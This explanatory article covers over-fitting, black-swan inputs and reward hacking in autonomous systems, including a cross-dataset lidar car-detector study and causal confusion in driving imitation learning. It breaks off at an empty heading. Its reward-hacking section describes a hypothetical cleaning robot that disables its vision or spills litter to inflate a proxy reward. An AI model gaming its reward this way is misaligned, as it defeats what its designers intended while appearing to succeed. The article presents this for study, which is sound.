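# Over-fitting, black-swan inputs and reward hacking in the machine learning components of autonomous systems

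## Three ways a learned component can fail

An autonomous system is a physical or software system that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include self-driving cars, racing drones, aircraft that taxi by camera, traffic-signal controllers and software agents that write code. Many contain at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules.

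Training can give a component abilities that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as telling a cyclist from a shadow, but it also produces three kinds of failure that hand-written software does not have. The component can over-fit, matching its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. It can meet a black-swan input, a rare and consequential situation that was absent from its training data. It can also fail through reward hacking, getting a high score from a badly written reward while doing badly at what its designers wanted.

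### Where learned components sit

A conventional self-driving car divides its work into stages. Perception turns camera, radar and laser signals into a list of nearby objects. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns the path into steering and braking commands. Engineers can use a learned component at any of these stages. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes neural networks used for perception, traffic prediction, decision making and control. In an end-to-end design, one network instead turns sensor data directly into steering and speed.

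A wrong output from a learned component does harm through the parts of the system that act on it. A white paper by fortiss, a German research institute, uses the example of automatic emergency braking, in which a learned component senses the surroundings, a decision module assesses the situation, and the system then starts a manoeuvre. If the learned component labels a pedestrian as road, the decision module receives a description of an empty road and does not brake, which would be correct if the road were empty. Nothing later in the system has malfunctioned, but at 30 miles per hour the car travels 13 metres for every second the error lasts. The National Academies give a factory example, in which a robot mistakes a worker for an object it should move.

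Errors can also compound. A small steering mistake changes what the camera records a moment later, and the next output depends on that image. This effect appears in a closed-loop test, where the component's outputs change what happens next, but not in an open-loop test, which scores the outputs against a recording.

The choice of architecture affects how easily engineers can trace and contain a mistake. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) distinguishes symbolic components, whose logical rules an engineer can read and check, from components such as neural networks, which are much harder to inspect. He recommends symbolic components for high-level decisions and learned ones for jobs like recognising objects, with a governor (a separate program that can block a bad output) between the two. An end-to-end network has fewer places for such a check. In *Edge Cases and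 the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman (2026) writes that end-to-end learning seems to produce sophisticated behaviour with less upfront engineering effort. He speculates that it also makes bad behaviour hard to correct, because engineers have to work out which training data would change it.

### The origin of the grouping

Luckcuck's paper is about formal verification, the use of mathematical methods to check that a system meets its specification. The three failures appear there as reasons for fitting a governor. In close paraphrase, Luckcuck defines them as follows:

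- Over-fitting: the component corresponds too closely to its training data, and so might not be reliable on real-world data.
- Black swan events: special cases that the component has not seen in the training data, and so might not react to correctly.
- Reward hacking: the component exploits an incorrectly specified reward function to gain rewards for unsafe actions or predictions.

He credits the list to the safety engineers Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, by way of a summary in another paper. The slides for Koopman and Wagner's *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016) warn of accidental correlations in training data and call inductive learning "vulnerable to black swan failures", but contain nothing on reward functions. All three problems appear in the intermediate paper, *Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018), which lists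 them as challenges for systems that learn from rewards and takes the idea of reward hacking from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The grouping is therefore a working list that engineers assembled from several sources without deriving it from a theory, and its three categories may overlap or be incomplete.

### Over-fitting

Over-fitting is a matter of degree, and measuring it means comparing two error rates. Suppose a component f receives an input x, such as a photograph, and should return the correct answer y, such as "pedestrian". Give each answer a loss ℓ of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The developers have n training examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), from a training distribution D, which is the probability distribution of situations behind their data. Then:

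- Training error: R_train(f) = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n
- True error: R_D(f) = the expected value of ℓ(f(x), y) for a new example (x, y) from D
- Generalisation gap: R_D(f) − R_train(f)

A component with a training error of 1% and a true error of 9% has a gap of eight percentage points. The textbook example of over-fitting is a curve fitted to ten noisy measurements of a straight-line relationship. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through all ten points, but it swings far from the line between them, so it predicts an eleventh measurement badly.

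Nobody can compute the true error, since that would take every situation D could produce. Developers estimate it by setting aside m examples that play no part in training and counting the errors on those. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how misleading that count can be. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_D(f) ≤ R_test(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

With 10,000 held-out images, a test error of 2%, and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.012. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the true error is below about 3.2%. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of images, making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images.

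The bound holds only under certain conditions, all of which are hard to meet in practice. One is that the test images had no influence on f. A team that compares K candidate networks on the same images and keeps the best must replace 1/δ with K/δ in the logarithm. With a thousand candidates, the margin in the example grows from 1.2 to 2.2 points. Another condition is that the examples are independent, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If the 10,000 images come from only 100 drives, the cautious choice is m = 100, which increases the original margin from 1.2 to 12 points.

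The condition that matters most for an autonomous system is that the test examples come from the same distribution as the situations it will meet in use. Write R_use for the error in use. Then, exactly,

R_use = R_train + (R_D − R_train) + (R_use − R_D)

The middle bracket is the generalisation gap, which a held-out test can expose. The last bracket is the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in use and those in the training data. No amount of held-out data from D gives information about this effect. Luckcuck's phrase "real-world data" covers both brackets, as does much informal talk of over-fitting.

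A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use. Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. In such data, where nobody wears a yellow raincoat, the color yellow can reliably predict a road sign. A held-out test set from the same fair-weather drives would contain the same coincidence, so the component would pass.

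Racing drones provide a physical example of over-fitting. The National Academies report that drones with learned control beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but the human champions easily outflew them after a small change to the track. No number of test flights on the original track would have revealed this weakness.

A training error of zero does not by itself show harmful over-fitting. A perfect fit is a warning sign in the polynomial example, and older textbooks generalise from cases like it. But modern networks often have more adjustable weights than training examples, and they routinely reach a training error at or near zero while doing well on held-out data. When the training error is zero, the gap between training error and true error equals the true error, which might be 2% or 90%.

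A simple experiment separates the two cases. If the labels on a set of photographs in ten equally common classes are shuffled at random, a large network can still memorise every label, but it is wrong on about 90% of new photographs, no better than guessing. The same network trained on the correct labels also reaches zero training error, but it may be wrong on only a few per cent of new photographs. Because the training errors are identical, the two networks can be distinguished only by testing them on held-out data. Countless settings of the weights fit the correct labels perfectly, and the usual training method tends to find comparatively simple ones, which helps explain why the second network does well. Theorists can prove this for some simple models, but their account of large networks is incomplete.

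### Black-swan inputs

The term "black swan" comes from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, whose prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007) gives such an event three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. Its impact is extreme. And people explain it after the fact, which makes it look predictable.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "black swan" more loosely. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, start from "rare and high-risk events" and note that the field has no comprehensive definition. They argue that even an unchanging environment can produce black swans, when people treat a possible event as impossible and misjudge how harmful it would be. This disputes the common assumption that black swans come from a changing world. Jin and Lee (2025), in the position paper *AI Safety Must Embrace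 an Antifragile Perspective*, add that many black swans become merely rare events once people partly understand them. Luckcuck's definition depends only on whether the training data contained the case, and not on a human observer.

An input can be a black swan in the looser sense but not in Taleb's. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. Such a sign surprises nobody who works there, so it fails Taleb's first attribute, but hardly any driving dataset will include one. The looser sense is more useful to engineers, because they can search a dataset for a situation but cannot survey everybody's expectations. It must still require the input to be consequential, because otherwise harmless novelties such as an unfamiliar cloud would count as black swans.

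A situation can be missing from the training data in several ways. Koopman imagines data in two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. A damp road falls between the clusters, and a frozen road falls far outside both. The obvious remedy for both is to collect data in the missing conditions. Spilled oil on a dry road is harder to cover, because it belongs to the distribution that the dry-road data should represent but is too rare to have turned up.

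Familiar objects in new combinations can also cause failures. Any good dataset contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker flips it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) adds signs that are tilted, half-hidden or made of lights, and signs that a driver should ignore because they are on a shirt, on an open gate or upside down in a traffic officer's hand.

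Elementary probability gives the size of the problem. Suppose an event has probability p of occurring in any one mile, and miles are independent. One mile misses the event with probability 1 − p, so n miles all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The logarithm of that is n × ln(1 − p), and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Therefore

P(event missing from n miles) ≈ e^(−np)

If the data cover just enough miles to expect one occurrence, so that np = 1, the chance of having none is e^(−1), or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three times as many miles. Koopman and Wagner use the same exponential for the chance that a test programme has no crashes, also assuming representative and independent miles. Koopman later calls severe crashes an inverse lottery win and illustrates the problem with a dataset of a million lottery tickets. At odds of 1 in 292 million, there is a 99.7% chance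 that the dataset doesn't include the grand prize, the outcome ticket buyers care about most.

A heavy tail is a large number of individually rare situations whose combined probability is too high to ignore, even if any one of them might be tolerable. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of event, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per mile, and the training set covers a million miles. Each kind has a 0.368 probability of being absent from the training set, so about 368 kinds never appear. Together, those 368 have a probability of 368 in a million per mile, so the car meets one of them roughly every 2,700 miles. Koopman and Wagner put the average New York medallion taxi at 70,000 miles a year. A car driven that far would meet an event of a kind absent from its training about 26 times a year.

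More data helps, but how much depends on the shape of the tail:

| Kinds of event | Chance of each, per mile | Miles of data | Kinds never seen (expected) | Miles between unseen events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 368 | 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 0.05 | 22 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 9,048 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 3,679 | 2,700 |

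In the top two rows, a tenfold increase in data nearly solves the problem. The bottom two rows have the same total rate of odd events, one per thousand miles, but spread it over rarer kinds, so the same increase only lengthens the interval from 1,100 miles to 2,700. Real traffic presumably mixes both patterns and includes ever rarer kinds of events. Koopman doubts that developers will solve the heavy-tail problem by training in the foreseeable future, and says the relevant question is whether they can catch enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable.

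Developers can use a method from I. J. Good and Alan Turing to estimate how often they will encounter kinds of event missing from their data. They divide the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the data by the number of miles the data covers. In the 1,000-kind example, about 368 kinds appear exactly once in a million miles, which gives one event of an unseen kind every 2,700 miles and matches the direct calculation. However, someone must first sort traffic into kinds, and the stop-sign examples suggest that this sorting would be quite arbitrary.

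An ordinary held-out test is poor at detecting failures on kinds of input that the training data lacked. In the same example, a further 100,000 miles set aside for testing would contain about 37 encounters with such kinds. Even if the component failed in every one, its failure rate per mile would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points, while Hoeffding's margin for 100,000 miles is about 0.4 points. The test results would include these failures, but their effect on the average would be too small to notice.

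A network may mishandle a case even if it appeared once in the training data. Mallozzi and colleagues point out that training minimises an average cost, which gives no guarantee for corner cases, and that retraining a network on a missed case risks making it "unlearn" correct behaviour.

### Reward hacking

Some learned components label images, while others choose actions by following a policy, which is a rule that turns each observation into an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and developers train it in one of two main ways. In imitation learning, they record an expert, such as a human driver, and train the policy to give the expert's action for each recorded observation. This is much like training a component to label photographs, with the expert's actions as the labels. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error, often in a simulator. After each action,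 a formula returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

Reinforcement learning can find behaviour that no expert has demonstrated, but somebody has to write the reward formula. OpenAI recommends learning from demonstrations as one way to avoid this. In its example of a racing game, nearly all human players try to finish the course, so a policy that copies them would also drive toward the finish. However, the policy then depends on what the recorded demonstrations contain.

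What the designers want is the true reward, and the measurable formula on which they train is the proxy reward. Most projects need a proxy because the true reward ("drive safely and considerately", say) is not something a computer can calculate after every action. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if an increase in its expected total can never reduce the expected total of the true reward. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the two expected totals under a policy π. A proxy is then hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

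J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

As an example of reward hacking, Mallozzi and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess and learns to disable its own vision. If the designer instead rewards each act of cleaning, the robot may learn to make a mess and then clean it up.

In a numerical example of the second design, the floor starts with 10 pieces of litter. The proxy gives 1 point for each piece the robot picks up. The true reward is 10 minus the number of pieces on the floor at the end of the shift. Under the tidy policy, the robot picks up all 10 pieces and stops. Under the spilling policy, it picks up all 10 pieces, then repeatedly tips out its bin and collects them again. It tips out the bin four times, and the shift ends with 4 pieces still on the floor.

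| Policy | Pieces picked up | Pieces left | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Spilling | 46 | 4 | 46 | 6 |

The proxy gives the worse policy more than four times the score of the better one, so training that works as intended will move towards spilling. A designer who thinks of the trick can deduct c points for each piece the robot spills. The spilling policy then scores 46 − 40c, and the tidy policy scores higher once c exceeds 0.9. A penalty of half a point leaves the spilling policy ahead, even though it looks like a safeguard. A larger penalty prevents this trick but not others that the designer hasn't imagined.

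More training does not fix this, because a clumsy robot might never find the trick and a well-trained one is more likely to. The trick does not have to be dangerous. Luckcuck's definition mentions only unsafe actions and predictions, but Skalse and colleagues' definition covers any loss of true reward, such as when a floor has 4 pieces of litter on it.

### A different test for each

A component over-fits when it learns details of its training sample that do not recur in fresh examples from the same source. A held-out set of such examples is the right tool for detecting this.

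Black-swan inputs are a problem because the world contains more kinds of situation than any dataset, so developers have to search for the missing ones or create them. Koopman and Wagner recommend injecting such events into tests, and report that feeding abnormal inputs to autonomous vehicles commonly revealed defects that extensive field testing had missed. Most of the defects they list are conventional software faults, such as mishandled numbers and clocks that run backwards, so their experience supports the method but doesn't show how well it works on learned components. An out-of-distribution detector can complement this testing by running alongside the component and estimating whether each input is unlike the training data.

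Testing on fresh data or strange inputs may not reveal reward hacking. The component may encounter only familiar situations and score well in all of them, because the objective is faulty and the test uses the same objective. Detecting the fault requires a second measure of success that was not used in training. For the cleaning robot, a person could count the litter on the floor at the end of the shift.

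## Car detectors trained in Germany and tested in the United States

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained the same car detector separately on five driving datasets and tested each version on all five. The version trained on scenes from around Karlsruhe, Germany, scored 82.5 out of 100 on new scenes from the same area and 11.9 on scenes from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. Most of the drop came from differences in car size between the two countries. An ordinary test on held-out Karlsruhe scenes did not reveal this problem. Researchers still disagree about whether to call such a failure over-fitting.

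### From laser points to a score

A lidar sensor measures distances by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. One sweep produces a cloud of points with three coordinates each. PointRCNN, the main detector in the study, processes this cloud in two stages. The first network computes a description of each point from the points around it and proposes rough boxes where there might be a car. The second network refines each box. For each car, PointRCNN outputs a box with a position, heading, length, width and height, plus a confidence score.

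The laser reaches only the sides of a car that face the sensor, so the detector must infer the position of the far side based only on the cars in its training data.

To score a box, the researchers divide the volume it shares with the true box by the total volume the two boxes cover. A box counts as correct if its score exceeds 0.7. This standard is strict, because a perfectly centred box that is 13% too large in every dimension scores 0.69 and fails.

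Average precision (AP) combines these verdicts into one number. The scorer goes through the boxes from most to least confident, tracking the share of boxes so far that are correct (precision) and the share of real cars found (recall). AP is the mean precision over all levels of recall. Suppose there are two cars and three boxes, and the most confident box is right, the second is wrong and the third is right. Precision is 100% when the first car is found and 67% when the second is found, so AP is about 83%.

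The study's figures below are for its easy category, which contains unobstructed cars within 30 metres.

### Five datasets

| Dataset | Where recorded | Lidar | Average car (length × width × height, metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | One 64-beam unit | 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | Two 32-beam units | 4.51 × 1.96 × 1.69 |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | One 32-beam unit | 4.64 × 1.96 × 1.73 |
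| Lyft | Palo Alto | One roof unit, two on the bumper | 4.73 × 1.91 × 1.71 |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | Five units | 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 |

In the results, each row is a training set and each column a test set:

| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
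| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

Some test sets are harder than others, so the fair comparison is between scores in the same column. Even the detector trained on nuScenes scored only 38.1 on the nuScenes test set, probably because the single 32-beam sensor returns about a tenth as many points per car as Waymo's five units. In every column, the locally trained detector scored highest.

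A detector trained in the United States also failed in Germany. It scored 13.1 in Karlsruhe, even though its training data, from Waymo, covered three cities, rain and night driving. KITTI is a narrow dataset, recorded by day in clear weather, so it is perhaps unsurprising that detectors trained on it did poorly abroad.

### Tracing the loss to car size

A detector can score low because it misses cars or because it finds them but draws the boxes badly. To tell which was happening, Wang and colleagues lowered the overlap required between predicted and true boxes on KITTI, the German dataset. Once the requirement fell below about 0.4, detectors trained elsewhere scored roughly as well as the one trained on KITTI, so they were finding the cars and their errors were in the boxes.

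Next, the researchers corrected the dimensions of every detected box that overlapped a real car's box by more than 0.2, without changing its position or heading. The German detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1, and the Waymo detector's score on KITTI rose from 13.1 to 78.2. The uncorrected boxes were also evidence that car size was a source of error, because in Karlsruhe the Waymo detector drew boxes close to the size of the cars in Waymo's data.

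The average KITTI car has a volume of 9.6 cubic metres and the average Waymo car 18.1, so even a perfectly placed Waymo-sized box around the average KITTI car has an overlap of 0.53, which is too low to count as a correct detection. For the other three datasets the overlap is between 0.61 and 0.65, which is also too low. The detectors still scored above zero, partly because cars vary in size and partly because the visible points moved the predicted sizes part of the way towards the true ones.

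Car size explains only part of the gap, however. Supplying cars' true dimensions also helps a detector tested where it was trained, so a fair comparison supplies them to both detectors. In the study's supplement, which reports this comparison, the German detector trails the local one by 9 points instead of 73 on Waymo, and by 13 instead of 25 on nuScenes. Size therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap on Waymo and about half on nuScenes.

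The sensor matters too. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a car's dataset from its laser points. It was right at least 97% of the time, much more often than a classifier given only the car's dimensions. The sensor difference was therefore easier to detect than the size difference, although size did more harm. A second detector, PIXOR, was more sensitive to the sensor difference. Judged on the boxes' footprints alone, PIXOR trained on Waymo scored 9.8 on KITTI. Its score rose to 28.6 when the researchers resampled the point clouds to make their densities more similar.

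*An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, 2024) tested nine designs and supports the diagnosis. Many of the designs start from a template box, called an anchor, whose dimensions are close to those of the average object in the training data. Changing only the anchor's size raised the KITTI score of one Waymo-trained detector, SECOND, from 16.4 to 66.8 without retraining. Eskandar chose the new size using labelled KITTI data, so the result shows the possible gain rather than the gain a developer would get in a new place without labelled data. However, the best anchor was always smaller than the original, even where the local cars were larger, so the anchor cannot be acting as a plain estimate of car size.

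An AP of 11.9 doesn't separate missed cars from undersized boxes, which are different hazards for a self-driving car. With an undersized box, the planner would still detect an obstacle, but could place the car's end up to 0.9 metres from its true position if a Waymo-sized car gets a KITTI-sized box.

### Rescaling the cars, or labelling a few local scenes

Because the detectors mostly found the cars, Wang and colleagues expected small corrections to fix much of the error. The simplest correction was to add the difference in average car size between the training and test data to every predicted box. This often made the results worse, because the predicted sizes had already shifted partway toward those in the test data, so adding the full difference overshot.

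Their main remedy, statistical normalisation, changes the training data instead. To prepare the German detector for Waymo, they enlarged the box around every labelled German car by 0.91 metres in length, 0.49 in width and 0.26 in height. They stretched the laser points inside each box to match and trained the detector further on the altered scenes. This needs the average size of American cars but no labelled American scenes. Their other remedy, few-shot fine-tuning, trains the detector further on ten labelled scenes from the new place.

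| Method | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Size difference added to predictions | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Training cars rescaled | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Ten local scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Trained locally | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Rescaling recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy in each direction, and further training on ten local scenes recovered nearly four-fifths. On somewhat harder KITTI scenes, detectors trained on Lyft and Waymo data and then on 20 local scenes roughly matched one trained from scratch on 500 local scenes.

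Average car sizes are also easy to get. Wang and colleagues used car sales data to find average lengths of 5.15 metres in the United States and 4.40 metres in Germany. Rescaling with these figures worked slightly less well than rescaling with the datasets' own averages, but was still clearly better than no correction.

Neither remedy always helps. Rescaling did little between American datasets, where the cars were already similar in size, and sometimes reduced accuracy. Further training on ten local scenes lowered the Lyft detector's score on nuScenes from 23.9 to 17.7.

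### Over-fitting or distribution shift

Wang and colleagues write that the German detector had "over-fitted to its training domain". *ST3D* (2021), a follow-up that adapts detectors without local labels, attributes the same problem to "domain-shifts".

The first argument for distribution shift is that the detector scored 82.5 on KITTI scenes it had not trained on, so its generalisation gap cannot explain a fall to 11.9. The detector had not memorised noise either, because 3.89 metres is a good estimate of a car's length in Karlsruhe when its far end is hidden, and a detector that ignored this would do worse there. Adding more data from the same source, the usual remedy for over-fitting, would only make the estimate of German car sizes more precise.

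The case for calling this over-fitting is that the developers presumably wanted a detector that works on cars in general, not just cars in Karlsruhe. If the relevant distribution covers all the places where people drive, KITTI's thousands of images sample only one city. The detector has then over-fitted at the level of whole datasets, because it has fitted a detail of that sample that does not recur in the next city drawn from the same distribution. Luckcuck's definition allows this reading because it refers to "real-world data". Current usage allows it too. For example, *CoIn3D* (Kuang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) says that training with cameras at one height causes overfitting to the way the ground recedes in the image.

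The two readings differ on whether removing the habit should lower accuracy in the city where the detector was trained. It should if the habit carries real information about that city. Eskandar found such a drop for car size. Randomly resizing the cars in Waymo's training data raised SECOND's score on KITTI from 16.4 to 41.9 but lowered its score on Waymo from 57.4 to 49.0.

*GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025) argues that lidar detectors rely too much on where objects sit relative to the sensor because they usually receive each point's absolute coordinates. It replaces the coordinates with a summary of the local shape around each point. When detectors were trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, this beat the previous best method by more than 21 points, averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists. It did not reduce performance when the training and test data came from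 the same dataset.

The difference in car size is therefore better described as distribution shift, while dependence on absolute position is closer to what people usually mean by over-fitting. Testing on held-out data from Germany would not have revealed either problem.

### Testing somewhere else

Developers can detect this kind of over-fitting by testing on a whole place, sensor or fleet held out from training, instead of on a random share of the images. Such a test would have quickly exposed the problem in the German detector, because a 70-point difference shows up in a small sample.

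Testing in a few cities can't certify that a detector will work everywhere. If each city counts as one independent test example, with an error between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is √(ln 20 / 2), or 1.22, for one city. That guarantees nothing, because the error can't exceed 1. With five cities the margin is still 0.55.

A cross-dataset score also reflects several causes at once. Waymo labels every kind of vehicle as a car, so a detector trained on its data will mark trucks as cars and lose points on datasets that label trucks separately. Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that transfer scores combine the effects of changes in appearance and changes in label definitions. Sensor differences also affect the scores.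 *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) notes that standard datasets each have a fixed sensor arrangement, so nobody can use them to isolate the effect of moving a camera. A simulator can render the same street for two arrangements. With real data, developers can correct one suspected factor at a time, as Wang and colleagues did with box sizes.

### Current detectors

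Newer designs have overtaken those scored in 2020, but large losses persist. For lidar, the hardest remaining transfer is from dense to sparse sensors. Malić and colleagues achieved relatively little improvement from Waymo to nuScenes and cite this as the main limitation. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports severe degradation when CenterPoint, a widely used detector, moves from Argoverse 2 to nuScenes, and also attributes it to the sensors. Transfer involving KITTI remains difficult too. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), a new training method for labelling individual laser points improved transfer between Waymo and nuScenes by 7 to 8% but slightly worsened transfer to and from KITTI.

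Camera detectors can lose even more accuracy. In *MAGneT-3D*, Kotb, Meier and colleagues (2026) trained StreamPETR on single-camera video from nuScenes. It scored 26.5 on nuScenes, 4.8 on Waymo, 5.0 on Lyft and 8.2 on ONCE, a Chinese dataset. A box counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre, so these scores are not comparable with those from 2020, and errors in car size cannot explain the drop.

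Kotb's team also traced part of the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar datasets to the field of view of the training camera. StreamPETR starts its search from a fixed set of candidate positions, and training on nuScenes had concentrated these within that camera's field of view. On ONCE, which has a wider camera, the real objects spanned 92 degrees but StreamPETR's detections spanned only 73. Computing the candidates from each image instead raised the average score on unfamiliar datasets from 6.0 to 8.4. The score rose to 12.3, compared with 28.5 on nuScenes, when the team also trained the detector to make larger corrections to its candidates and removed duplicate detections.

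Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested released detectors on new vehicles. They cite a camera detector that was trained on nuScenes and scores 4.0 on Waymo, compared with 55.2 for one trained on Waymo. The best retraining method, from Kuang and colleagues, reaches 38.1. Another detector trained on nuScenes scored 4.1 on Zhu and colleagues' own five-camera vehicle. Redrawing the images to imitate the original cameras raised this to 20.0, and correcting for camera height raised it to 20.7. The detector had learned from frames half a second apart but was receiving ten a second, so its memory covered too short a period. Spacing the frames in its memory half a second apart again raised the score to 42.0, without retraining or local labels.

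Pooling datasets has had mixed results. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) found that mixing datasets improved detection in 2D images by up to 4% but worsened 3D detection by nearly 20% in some settings. *UniFlow* (2025) found that pooling helps a lidar model estimate motion, and suggests that object detection benefits less because each dataset defines its categories differently.

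Large-scale pretraining looks more promising. *TOLiD* (2026) trains a lidar model to reproduce the internal features of a large image model, using five datasets with different sensors. With a small labelling network added and trained on one dataset, the model achieved the best accuracy to date on four pairs of unlike sensors. An entry described in *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) was pretrained on six lidar datasets, but its developers still used a hand-written step to rotate and shift every scene to a standard ground plane rather than leave sensor height to the learned component.

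*WildDet3D* (2026) is a camera-based detector that accepts a text description of what to look for. It was trained on Omni3D, a collection that includes KITTI, nuScenes and several indoor datasets, and scored 40.3 on Argoverse 2 without training on it, 16.5 points above the earlier model 3D-MOOD. Supplying the true distances raised the score by only 0.1, so misjudged distance, a common weakness of camera detectors, did not limit its score. The 16.5-point gain does not show how much accuracy WildDet3D still loses when tested on a new dataset. Measuring that loss would require a comparison with a detector trained on Argoverse 2.

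## Driving policies that repeat the driver's last action

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy only on recordings of an expert driving. The inputs usually include the car's speed or recent movements, which predict the next action very well because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a tenth of a second earlier. A policy can therefore match the recordings closely while using little information about the road. Held-out recordings contain the same regularity, so the policy also does well on them, and the problem appears only when it drives.

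### The stopped car that stays stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes one form of this shortcut as the inertia problem. The paper's driving policy receives a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". It needs the speed because a single still image doesn't show whether the car must accelerate or brake to reach the right speed.

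Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while a recorder saves ten frames a second, producing 300 frames with a speed of zero. The driver stays off the accelerator in the first 299 frames and presses it in the last, when the light is green. A policy that has learned "if the speed is zero, stay off the accelerator" matches the driver in 299 frames, or 99.7%, without having to find a small traffic light in the image. A policy that uses the light gets all 300 right, but over hours of driving, the one missed frame hardly affects the training error.

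When the second policy drives the car and stops at a light, it stays off the accelerator because the speed is zero, so the speed is still zero in the next frame. The car stays stopped even after the light turns green. An error in one frame out of 300 is enough to end the trip, because there is no human driver to press the accelerator as there was in the recording.

### More input, worse driving

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the general explanation. They imagine two policies trained on the same drives. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. The first policy learns to brake when the light is on, which is almost always right in the recordings because braking lasts for many frames. On the road the light comes on only after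 the policy itself has braked, so it never starts. The second policy has less information and has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car.

The driver's previous action Aₜ₋₁ affects the current observation Xₜ, through the speed or the brake light, and resembles the next action Aₜ. Parts of Xₜ therefore correlate with Aₜ without causing it. Behaviour cloning learns p(Aₜ | Xₜ), the probability of an action given what the recordings show. Safe driving requires p(Aₜ | do(Xₜ)), the probability of an action if somebody set the observation by hand. For example, if a passenger switched on the brake light, the driver wouldn't brake, even though the light and braking occur together in the recordings.

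The dashboard is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simple control tasks, including controlling a simulated one-legged robot and playing the Atari game Pong. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one network in each pair the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, this was a small symbol drawn on the screen. Both networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The networks without the extra input approached the expert's scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the network that received the previous action had lower held-out error but played worse.

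Dequan Wang and colleagues ran a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that saw the car's past path predicted held-out actions better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when driving, it covered about half the distance that the other policy did and averaged 6.5 collisions against the other's 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in distance is stronger evidence.

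These policies fail because of distribution shift, which they cause themselves once their own actions determine their inputs. They do well on held-out recordings, so their generalisation gap is small and over-fitting in the strict sense is not the cause. Researchers disagree about whether it helps to describe the problem in causal terms. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that denied any causal confusion and attributed the failures to covariate shift (a change in the inputs) driven by feedback. It calls these failures a persistent hazard of imitation learning under either name.

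### Ten times the data

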